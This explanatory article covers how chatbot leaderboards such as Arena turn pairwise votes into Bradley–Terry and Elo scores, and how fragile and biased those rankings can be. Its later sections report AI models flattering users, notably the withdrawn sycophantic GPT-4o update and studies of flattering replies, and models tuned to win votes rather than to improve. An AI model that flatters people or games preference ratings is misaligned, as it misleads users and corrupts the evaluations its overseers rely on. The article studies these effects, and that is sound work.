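One win rate is enough to compare two versions of a chatbot. Comparing ten chatbots in pairs can produce 45 win rates, which evaluators usually combine into a single ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each chatbot one strength score. Arena, the public voting site, uses this method to rank hundreds of chatbots.

### Win rates and their intervals

Suppose raters prefer chatbot A to chatbot B in 60 of 100 comparisons. A's win rate is 60%, and its 95% interval is

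60% ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 50.4% to 69.6%

These votes only just rule out a tie, and the true interval is wider if a few people cast most of them.

A chatbot's win rate is hard to interpret without knowing its opponents. A chatbot that wins 70% of its comparisons with a weak rival may well be worse than one that wins less often against a strong rival. Averaging each chatbot's win rates doesn't help much, because it penalises any chatbot that happened to meet strong opponents.

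### The Bradley–Terry model

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that takes the opponent into account. Each chatbot has a strength, which is a positive number, and

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

This matches a rule from psychology, in which people choose each of two options with a probability proportional to its worth (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*).

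If A beats B 60% of the time, A is 1.5 times as strong as B, because 60 / 40 = 1.5. If B also beats C 60% of the time, A is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as strong as C. The model then predicts that A will beat C 2.25 / 3.25 = 69% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

Adding is easier than multiplying, so software works with the natural logarithm of each strength and calls it the score:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

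The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes none of them, so whoever runs the ranking has to choose a reference point. Thurstone's method, which uses a bell curve instead, gives almost the same prediction for A against C (69.4%, compared with 69.2%).

Real win rates rarely fit together this neatly. Suppose 100 raters do compare A with C, and only 55 of them prefer A. No set of three scores can produce 60%, 60% and 55%, so the software looks for the scores that make the actual votes most probable. The probability of all 300 votes is called the likelihood:

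P(A beats B)⁶⁰ × P(B beats A)⁴⁰ × P(B beats C)⁶⁰ × P(C beats B)⁴⁰ × P(A beats C)⁵⁵ × P(C beats A)⁴⁵

When this product is largest, each chatbot's predicted number of wins equals its actual number (115 for A, 100 for B and 85 for C). The fitted win rates are 55% for A over B, 55% for B over C and 60% for A over C, each five points from the observed rate. This mismatch doesn't prove the model wrong, because the earlier prediction of 69% missed the observed 55% by about 1.8 standard errors, which chance could explain.

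### Points on the Elo scale

Leaderboards usually convert the scores to the scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess:

gap in points = 400 × log₁₀(win rate / (1 − win rate))

(The 400 belongs with base-10 logarithms. A difference between natural-log scores has to be multiplied by about 174 instead.)

| Comparison | Win rate | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60%, observed in 100 votes | 70 points | 3 to 144 points |
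| A over C, before anyone compares them | 69%, predicted | 141 points | About 43 to 239 points |

The first interval comes from putting 50.4% and 69.6% into the formula. The second is wider because it combines the errors from both comparisons in the chain. Estimating the A–B gap to within 10 points would take nearly 5,000 votes.

In chess, a player's Elo rating changes after every game. If A is 70 points ahead of B and the step size is 4, an A win moves 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 points from B to A, and a B win moves 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 points the other way. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, point out that this running score never converges, which helps if the competitors are changing. Fitting all votes at once gives scores that converge on the true ones, if fixed true scores exist. A released model mostly stays the same, so fitting all votes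 at once makes more sense. Arena began with running Elo updates and switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, though people still call its scores "Elo".

### Ties and uneven pairing

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't account for ties. Arena therefore counts each win as two wins, and each tie as one win for each model. In the earlier example with 30 votes for A, 20 for B and 50 ties, this puts A 35 points ahead, whereas discarding the ties would put it 70 ahead. It is therefore hard to interpret a published gap without knowing how ties were counted.

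Other models include ties directly. In the Rao–Kupper model, a rater names a winner only if the difference between the replies seems larger than a threshold. The model therefore predicts more ties between closely matched chatbots, and Arena's votes follow this pattern.

Some pairs also meet far more often than others. This affects only the precision of the scores if the model fits, but it changes the scores themselves if the model doesn't fit. In the earlier example, the win rates were 60%, 60% and 55%. If A and C meet 1,000 times while the other pairs still meet 100 times each, and the win rates stay the same, the fitted gap between A and C falls from 70 points to 40 because most of the votes now come from that pair.

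Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test of several ranking systems on withheld votes. Bradley–Terry was accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons. Glicko, another rating system from competitive games, was the most consistent when those numbers were uneven.

In July 2025, Arena began giving less weight to votes on pairs that appear often. In the example, this correction would restore the gap to 70 points. It also makes the intervals wider, because a few votes on a rare pair now carry a lot of weight.

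Lopsided records can also make scoring fail. A chatbot that has won all 20 of its comparisons has no finite score, because a higher score always makes that record more probable. The chatbots all get finite scores only if, however they are split into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other.

### Circular preferences and mixed audiences

A single score per chatbot can't represent group preferences that run in a circle. Suppose reply A to the sleepless job-seeker offers advice, B offers company and C offers a distraction. A third of raters rank them A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, even though each rater's ranking is consistent. Each reply wins as often as it loses, so the model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair.

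The only way to notice this is to compare the predicted and observed win rates for each pair. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests a related assumption, Luce's axiom, on Arena's public votes and other preference data, and reports that the axiom does not hold among similar models.

Predicting how A would fare against C from their results against B also assumes that the same kind of people judged both comparisons. Suppose programmers compared A with B, and 60% chose A, while people chatting for fun compared B with C, and 60% chose B. The model still predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time. But if programmers would choose C over B 70% of the time, then among programmers the odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 3/7 = 0.64. That is a win rate of 39%, so the ranking puts A and C in the wrong order for programmers.

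Changes in the prompts over time can also distort a ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Russian prompts rose from 1% of Arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. They simulated a ranking of four models in which the mix of tasks shifted halfway through. Retiring one model before the shift changed the final order of the others, because its old results no longer described how it would do on the new tasks. The simulation used extreme win rates (one model beat another 90% of the time on one task and 20% on the other), so it shows that this distortion is possible but doesn't estimate how much has occurred in practice.

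One remedy is to publish separate rankings by language or subject, as Arena does. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) looks for a ranking that works for users with different preferences, and treats the top few models as a committee that should represent those users. This could place a model that a minority loves above one that nearly everyone finds acceptable. That is sensible for someone choosing several models to try, but less so for someone choosing only one.

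### How Arena collects and scores votes

Visitors to Arena compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for either model, a tie, or "both bad" (*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, 2026). After each vote, the site reveals the models' names and picks new models for the next reply (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, 2026). A Bradley–Terry fit can only count a "both bad" vote as a tie or drop it. Its scores are relative, so they would not change if every model got worse by the same amount.

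Visitors can also pick two named models and compare them, but according to Arena's *FAQ* only votes on unnamed models count towards the ranking.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons since March 2026 and has counted those votes since May. Users favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry formula, as it had already done for style (covered in the next section).

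Arena filters out some votes before calculating the rankings. It strengthened these filters in July 2025. Limiting repeated prompts removed around 10% of votes, and prompts that tried to make a model reveal its identity accounted for less than 4%. Since September 2025, another filter has removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns.

A model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed. Under the Elo formula, 1,000 votes against equally good opponents give a confidence interval of about ±22 points.

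Arena shows this uncertainty as a range of places beside each model's rank. The best place is one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval. The worst is one more than the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's. *Arena-Rank*, which introduced the site's open-source ranking code when the site was called LMArena, includes a top ten calculated from votes released in July 2025. OpenAI's o3 was fourth with 1,079 points and an interval of 1,073 to 1,086. Among those ten models, its range runs from second to ninth.

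This range is cautious for any particular pair. Llama 4 Maverick's experimental version was ninth with 1,067 points, and its interval (1,059 to 1,075) overlaps o3's. But the 12-point gap between them is about 2.3 standard errors, which would be significant if someone had planned to compare just those two. Caution seems right when there are hundreds of models and no planned comparison.

Arena started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. In *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, Constantin (2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluations were earning $100 million a year by June 2026, more than three times the rate of the previous December. The customers include the companies whose models Arena ranks, which is a conflict of interest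 but not evidence that any score is wrong. Outsiders can check the published code, but Arena releases only some of the votes.

### Changing first place with two votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing as few as two of 57,477 Arena votes (0.003%) changed the leader from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. Both OpenAI models are now long out of date.

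Testing every possible pair of votes would mean refitting the model about 1.65 billion times. The researchers used a shortcut:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes.
2. Take the first-placed model and a close rival.
3. Use calculus to estimate how much removing each vote would change the gap between them, without refitting.
4. Remove the votes that do most to close the gap, refit the model and check whether the order has really changed.

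The last step ensures that every reported reversal is real. But the shortcut can miss reversals, so some rankings may be more fragile than the results suggest.

In the two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to models in 43rd and 45th place. Surprising results like these have the most influence. In the ranking model, a loss to an opponent that should win one time in 20 pulls a score down nearly twice as hard as a loss in an even match. Such votes are also the most likely to come from a rater's mistake or unusual taste. Other researchers have shown that votes planted to manipulate the ranking could also change the top places.

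Still, the ranking is less fragile than the 0.003% figure makes it seem. For a model with 5,000 votes, removing one unexpected loss raises the score by only about a fifth of a point. Two votes could change the leader only because the top two models were nearly tied. When the researchers removed 1% of votes at random, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. When they used Arena's intervals to decide which models shared first place, they had to remove 29 votes to change that group.

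Other rankings needed larger shares removed to change first place:

| Ranking | Votes or matches removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Arena for web search, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| Professional tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
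| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In MT-Bench, experts compared models' answers to 80 carefully written questions, each with a follow-up. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert raters and better questions made its ranking more robust. Expertise can't be the whole reason, because the ranking was also fairly robust when an AI model did the judging. A simpler explanation is that MT-Bench compared only six models, since the top two are much more likely to be nearly tied in a ranking of dozens.

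Collecting more votes doesn't necessarily make a ranking less sensitive to the removal of a small share of them. If A wins 51% of its comparisons with B, removing 2% of the votes, all of them wins for A, produces a tie. That is 20 votes out of 1,000, or 20,000 out of a million. The larger sample reduces the standard error of the win rate from 1.6 percentage points to 0.05, which makes the lead highly statistically significant, but removing 2% of the votes still erases it. According to the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, also titled *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, this kind of sensitivity depends on the size of the difference relative to the noise and does not disappear as data accumulates.

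Arena's visitors aren't a random sample of the people who will use a chatbot. If a few percent of future users have different preferences from those visitors, a chatbot that won 51% of the votes could lose its lead, however many visitors voted. More votes do help show whether a near-tie was an accident of a small sample.

### Private tests and Arena's reply

*The Leaderboard Illusion* draws on two million Arena comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They mainly object that companies could test many unnamed variants of a model and publish only the best result. They counted 27 such variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from any university.

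The highest of several scores tends to be an overestimate, because luck helps decide which one is highest. If a company enters 27 identical copies of one model and each gets 3,000 votes, each score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average two standard deviations above the mean, so the best copy's score will be about 13 points too high.

The simulation by Singh and colleagues produced much bigger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently. A summary box gives about 100 points for 10 variants and the main text gives about 50 points for 20, even though more variants should produce a larger gain. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and put the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the result of the simple calculation.

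The effect of luck on a released model's score fades as new people vote, but any real difference between the variants remains. If the true scores of a company's 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best will be about 40 points better than a typical one. Arena describes this as helping companies find their best models, which is fair to an extent. But a company that enters only one model can't choose among variants this way, and the winning variant may be the best only at pleasing Arena's visitors.

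Arena's published reply took up the paper's claims one at a time:

| Claim by Singh and colleagues | Arena's reply | How the two compare |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing can add about 100 points | The figure comes from an arbitrary simulation, and the true effect is small and temporary | Arena is right about luck, but real differences between variants last |
| Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069 | The intervals overlap, so this is noise | True, as the gap is about 1.1 standard errors. Four other models were placed between the copies, so their order was uncertain too |
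| Only favoured companies could test many variants, under an unstated policy | Any company could, under a policy public since March 2024, and Cohere itself tested nine models | Arena also promised to state explicitly that multiple variants are allowed, so the policy was probably unclear |
| Fully open-source models received only 8.9% of the data | Open models make up 40.9% | The paper counts models with downloadable weights separately, at 29.7%. Together that makes 38.6%, so there is little disagreement |
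| Training on Arena data can improve results by 112% | The test used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, not Arena's voters | Arena is right that the result doesn't measure a gain on the site itself |
| Large companies' models appear far more often, in up to 34% of a day's comparisons | The best models appear more often to give visitors a better experience | Both accept that it happens. The later reweighting limits the effect on scores |

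The 112% is the relative increase in a small model's win rate against one of Meta's models, which rose from 23.5% to 49.9% when 70% of the small model's training examples came from Arena. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Although an AI judged the comparisons, this is decent evidence that a company can make a model better at the kind of question Arena's visitors ask without making it better in general.

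Arena has since adopted some of the recommendations. It now keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 models had nearly or completely stopped appearing, while only 47 were officially listed as retired. Arena also marks a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public release.

Arena hasn't accepted the recommendation to publish every private score. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw any they don't want. Arena also claims in the policy that reweighting keeps scores unbiased however often each model appears. Reweighting does correct for uneven pairing, but not for a variant that scored well by chance or a model that was retired before the questions changed.

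### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, the Llama 4 model on Arena's leaderboard, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", turned out to differ from the one Meta had released for download. Arena wrote that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and changed its rules.

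The difference between the two versions was large. In the July 2025 top ten, the experimental version was one place above Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the November 2026 leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 161st and the downloadable Maverick was 260th. Some of this gap may come from the style adjustment, which the July calculation left out, and from changes in what people ask.

People really did prefer the experimental version's replies, so its score didn't depend on cheating in the voting. The ranking misled anyone who downloaded Llama 4 because the score belonged to a different model. Arena's rules now require a company that shows its model on the site before release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model if it finds a difference.

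### What a place in the ranking means

Converting points back into win rates shows how little separates the leading models. These gaps come from the leaderboard of 22 November 2026:

| Models | Gap | Expected win rate for the higher one |
|---|---|---|
| First and second, for prompts about software and IT | 1 point | 50.1% |
| First and second overall (Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon) | 7 points | 51.0% |
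| First and fifteenth overall | 34 points | 54.9% |
| First and Granite 4.1 8B, a much smaller model | 222 points | 78.2% |

The ranking is good evidence that Arena's visitors prefer Gemini 4 Carbon to Granite 4.1 8B. Their 222-point gap is far too large to result from a few odd votes, a lucky variant or a different tie rule.

The ranking gives much weaker grounds for calling Gemini 4 Carbon the best chatbot. Confirming a 7-point lead would take about 19,000 direct comparisons between the top two. Even if the lead is real, people would prefer the runner-up's reply 49 times out of 100. The lead also shrinks to one point on software prompts alone, so a change in what visitors ask could reverse it. A buyer choosing among the top fifteen would do better to compare prices or try three or four of them on the work they need done.

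A team that publishes a ranking should report each chatbot's score with an uncertainty interval and a range of possible ranks, how it counted ties, and the number of votes for each pair. It should also list the pairs whose observed win rates differ most from the predicted ones, because only these differences show where preferences form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) or where groups of raters prefer different chatbots.

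## Testing for biases in what raters prefer

A ranking shows which replies raters preferred, but not why. If an irrelevant feature, such as a reply's length, sways most raters the same way, they will agree with each other more. To find such a shared bias, a team has to vary that feature, keep everything else the same and see whether the ratings change.

### Anchoring on an example

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. In a rating task, the number could come from a scored example in the instructions. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, tested this with 77 workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers scored chatbot replies for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. About half of them also saw a reference reply with a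 score of 100 for each quality. These are the results for workers who answered both questions on one screen:

| | No reference | Reference scored 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 58.9 | 72.9 |
| ICC, readability | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| ICC, coherence | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The reference raised scores by 14 points and made raters look more reliable. All raters used the same kind of scale, unlike in the 2019 study by two of the same researchers, so a difference in scale can't explain the better agreement.

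The reference had a less consistent effect on agreement when each question had its own screen. It raised the ICC for coherence from 0.15 to 0.73 but slightly lowered it for readability, from 0.87 to 0.84. Each group had only about 20 people. The reference included a text as well as a number, and a good example can legitimately show raters what the researcher means by "coherent", so some of the extra agreement may be real.

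To test for anchoring, a team can show all raters the same example reply but label it a 2 for half of them and a 4 for the rest. If the raters who saw the 4 score every chatbot higher by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. If the gap between chatbots changes, the example is affecting the comparison between them.

Earlier questions can influence answers to later ones in a similar way. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of raters scored the overall quality of replies, while another group checked the same replies for errors before scoring them. The first group rated Falcon 40B above MPT 30B, by 3.79 to 3.76, and the second rated MPT higher, by 3.77 to 3.66. These gaps could be due to chance. The second group's overall scores also tracked errors more closely, but some of that would be expected because the same people gave the scores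 and marked the errors. Asking for the overall rating first prevents the error check from influencing it.

### First or second

The order of two replies can bias raters, because the first can set the standard for the second and the second is fresher in memory. The direction of the bias varies. In the study of text and speech, the second reply scored slightly higher, while Arena's visitors favoured the reply on the left. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for chatbots that converse aloud, found that position had almost no effect on human raters.

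Shuffling the order of responses stops position bias from favouring one chatbot, but the bias still moves win rates towards 50%. Suppose raters choose by position alone in 40% of comparisons and prefer chatbot B in 70% of the rest. B's win rate will be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) shows how much the order of the texts can matter when AI models do the choosing. The study gave the models each pair of texts in both orders. When Llama 3.1 70B chose between its own product descriptions and ones written by people, its choice depended on their order in 72% of the pairs. It picked the AI-written text 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time among pairs where it made the same choice in both orders.

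Raters would remember a pair if they saw it in both orders, so it is better to show each order to a different half of the raters. If B wins 62% of the time when shown second and 50% when shown first, the fair estimate is the average, 56%, and position shifts the result by 6 points in either direction. With 100 raters per order, the margin of error on that shift is about 7 points, so this check can detect only large effects.

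The shuffling also needs checking. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand persuasion, the right answer came second in most of the items that human raters saw. If those raters favoured the second option, they may have been biased towards it or simply correct.

### Confident mistakes

Checking a fact takes raters effort, whereas they notice a confident tone immediately. In their main experiment, Hosking and colleagues added a hidden instruction to each request, telling the chatbot to answer cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers then marked whether each reply contained a factual error. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table leaves out replies in which the chatbot refused to answer.

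| Hidden instruction | Replies with an error, according to crowdworkers | Replies with an error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order to the researchers. They reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious replies, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in authoritative ones.

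The researchers' sample was small, and they knew what they were testing for. Their percentages fit 6 errors in 48 cautious replies and 14 in 57 authoritative ones, so the higher error rate in authoritative replies may be due to chance. The evidence that crowdworkers missed more errors in authoritative replies is a bit stronger. The error rate they found was 5 points below the researchers' for cautious replies and 22 points below for authoritative ones, and the difference between those gaps is a little over two standard errors.

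Crowdworkers were told to look facts up, but few can have had time. They had to check both replies in each pair for seven kinds of error, and a typical pair probably took less than three minutes, since they earned £0.60 per pair and a median of over £13 an hour.

Ratings of overall quality and of assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness may raise quality ratings, or good replies may also sound more assertive.

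Later experiments with newer models support the idea that tone affects belief. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had people read an AI model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. In one part, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths with three levels of stated certainty. Both length and stated certainty affected how much people believed the answer, and longer explanations raised confidence even when they were no more accurate. People got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer.

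In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept what an AI partner told them. When the researchers added cautious wording to exactly the turns that were wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. But when the AI's own uncertainty determined where the cautious wording went, 13 of the 42 cautious turns were correct, and acceptance of those 13 fell from 87% to 49%. People evidently responded to the cautious wording whether or not it was justified.

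Differences in tone can also distort comparisons between languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 42% of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence or doubt in English were strong expressions of certainty, compared with 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. In Japanese, 59% were weak ones. A chatbot could therefore get higher accuracy ratings in Mandarin than in Japanese just because it sounds more certain.

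Asking crowdworkers about accuracy separately may not correct for bias, because they may not have the knowledge or time to answer. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring each quality separately made AI judges more accurate but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' ratings.

A team can directly test whether a confident tone makes raters miss errors. It takes replies that contain a known false fact, writes a confident and a cautious version of each, and gives the two versions to different raters. If raters catch half of the errors in the cautious versions, the team needs about 90 independent readings of each version to detect a fall to 30% in the confident ones. If tone makes a difference, the team should have fact-checkers with enough time and access to sources judge accuracy instead.

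### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel may prefer to hear that they were right. Developers call a chatbot sycophantic if it agrees with users or praises them more than they deserve.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's tests. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

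Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between side-by-side replies, and how people used the product. These users seemed to like the update, and automated test results generally looked good too, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

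Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. The update's numbers were good, and the company chose to release it rather than hold it back on the testers' impressions alone, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In its first statement, quoted by Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. Its explanation of the cause was an early assessment, and it published no figures from the A/B test. Still, the account shows that user preference and expert judgement disagreed, and that the company was wrong to rely on user preference.

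Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, directly tested how people rate flattering replies and how those replies affect them. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum, as the person the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. Each participant read an AI reply that either supported or criticised them. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on 7-point scales after flattering replies than after critical ones.

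| Measure | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Would use this AI again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |

A third experiment, with 801 people, gave similar results. Participants wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis of these messages, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50% after flattering ones.

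However, these experiments compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral group. For the real conflicts, Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Condemning every user isn't good advice either, so the higher ratings for flattery could partly reflect a dislike of unfair criticism, and people might rate balanced advice just as highly. Nobody knew who was at fault in the real conflicts, so the clearest evidence that flattery misled people comes from the imagined ones.

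Raters who didn't ask the question themselves may be less swayed by flattery. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) added flattery to replies to 100 opinionated questions, such as whether modern art is lazy. Three outside raters compared each flattering reply with a version without the flattery. They preferred the flattering version about half the time, while AI judges preferred it 75% to 85% of the time. But the flattery was cruder ("your insightful question") and might have annoyed the person asking too.

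The study planned earlier for the company's two versions would be exposed to this bias because its main question is which assistant people would rather use again. That is much like the question on which the flattering assistant scored 0.61 points higher. One remedy is to write up 50 disputes, each from both sides, and count how often each version tells both people they were right. Sometimes both will have a point, but the count shouldn't be higher for the new version than for the old one. The team can also ask users a week later what they did about the problem and whether they regret it.

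### Length and formatting

Long replies look thorough and lists look organised even before raters read them. In *MTalk-Bench*, both human raters and AI judges had a statistically significant length bias, of 12.9% and 17.3% respectively. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that AI judges chose the longer summary in about 74% of decided pairs, although the winning summaries were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. It also cites earlier evidence that people rate longer summaries higher.

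More words don't always help. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem.

Formatting shows a similar pattern. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a set of 2,500 human choices and found that people picked the reply with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. This doesn't prove the list was the reason, because replies with lists may also have been better.

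To isolate a feature's effect, the researchers had an AI model rewrite replies to add the feature, then rewrite them again to remove it. Raters compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should have affected both. AI models trained to predict human choices disagreed with the human majority on about 15% of the pairs that tested lists. The paper also reports that models preferred lists 89.5% of the time. If both figures describe the same models, people must have preferred the list in at least 74% of pairs.

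*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests AI judges with a simpler design that works equally well with people. One comparison is between a reply and the same reply with filler added. The other is between the complete reply and a cut-off version. Raters who care about quality and raters who care only about length will both reject the cut-off reply, so only the comparison with filler distinguishes them. Three of the AI judges preferred the padded reply, while Claude slightly preferred the original.

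### Adjusting a ranking for style

Software can count words and lists automatically, so a team can estimate their effect from votes it already has. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that then ran Arena, adds style to the Bradley–Terry model. With length as the only feature, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B + *w* × *d*))

Here *d* measures how much longer A's reply is, and *w* is the weight that raters give to length. To get *d*, the software first calculates

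(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

and then divides by the standard deviation of this ratio across all votes. Using a ratio makes sense because 20 extra words matter much more to a 20-word reply than to a 500-word one. Headings, bold text and lists each get their own *w* and *d*.

The software can estimate *w* along with the scores because the same chatbot's replies vary in length. If A tends to beat B by more when A's reply is unusually long, *w* is positive. If one chatbot's replies were always exactly twice as long as those of its only opponent, the software could not separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

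In LMSYS's fit, *w* was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. An extra standard deviation of length was worth about 43 points on the Elo scale, and one of lists about 5. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, because replies with many lists also tend to be long.

Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and always writes 400 words to B's 200. Suppose also that votes on other pairs of chatbots give a *w* of 0.249. The ratio is 200 / 600 = 0.33. If its standard deviation is 0.3, *d* is 1.11 and length contributes 0.249 × 1.11 = 0.28 to A's lead.

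| | Difference in scores | Elo points | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 0.41 | 70 | 60% |
| Part that goes with length | 0.28 | 48 | |
| After adjustment | 0.13 | 22 | 53% |

Adjusting for length and formatting together moved several models in Arena's 2024 ranking. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, though all three models are now long out of date.

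Evaluators have since added more features. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, include emojis and how positive a reply sounds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a rival ranking, also adjusts for loading time. Adjusting for loading time seems right for comparing writing quality, but users may reasonably care about speed.

### When longer replies are better

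The main objection to style adjustment is that extra length sometimes makes an answer better. If A's extra 200 words warn the user about a drug interaction, adjusting for length removes credit for a real improvement. LMSYS accepts this, noting that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. In the worked case, A's fair lead is 22 points if the whole effect of length is bias, 46 if half of it is, and 70 if none of it is.

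*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) treats reply length as one way a model influences an AI judge's choices, and adjusts for it. The adjusted win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer the model's reply if both replies were equally long. The adjustment raised the rank correlation with Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the AI judge had been giving length more weight than people did, but it doesn't show whether people gave it the right weight.

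An experiment can answer that by changing the lengths while controlling the content. An editor pads B's reply to 400 words without adding information, and condenses A's reply as far as possible without losing any. Someone else checks that no facts have appeared or disappeared. Raters then make three comparisons:

| Comparison | If raters reward length itself | If A's extra words carry useful content |
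|---|---|---|
| B padded to 400 words against the original B | Padded version wins | Original wins, or a tie |
| A's original against A condensed | Original wins | Condensed version wins, or a tie |
| A's original against B padded | A's lead shrinks | A keeps its lead |

The results may well fall between the two columns. With about 200 independent raters per comparison, the first two tests can detect a 60–40 preference. In the lawyers' study, about two-thirds of the preference for better answers was associated with length. But the rewritten answers could also have gained content, which is why the check by a second person matters.

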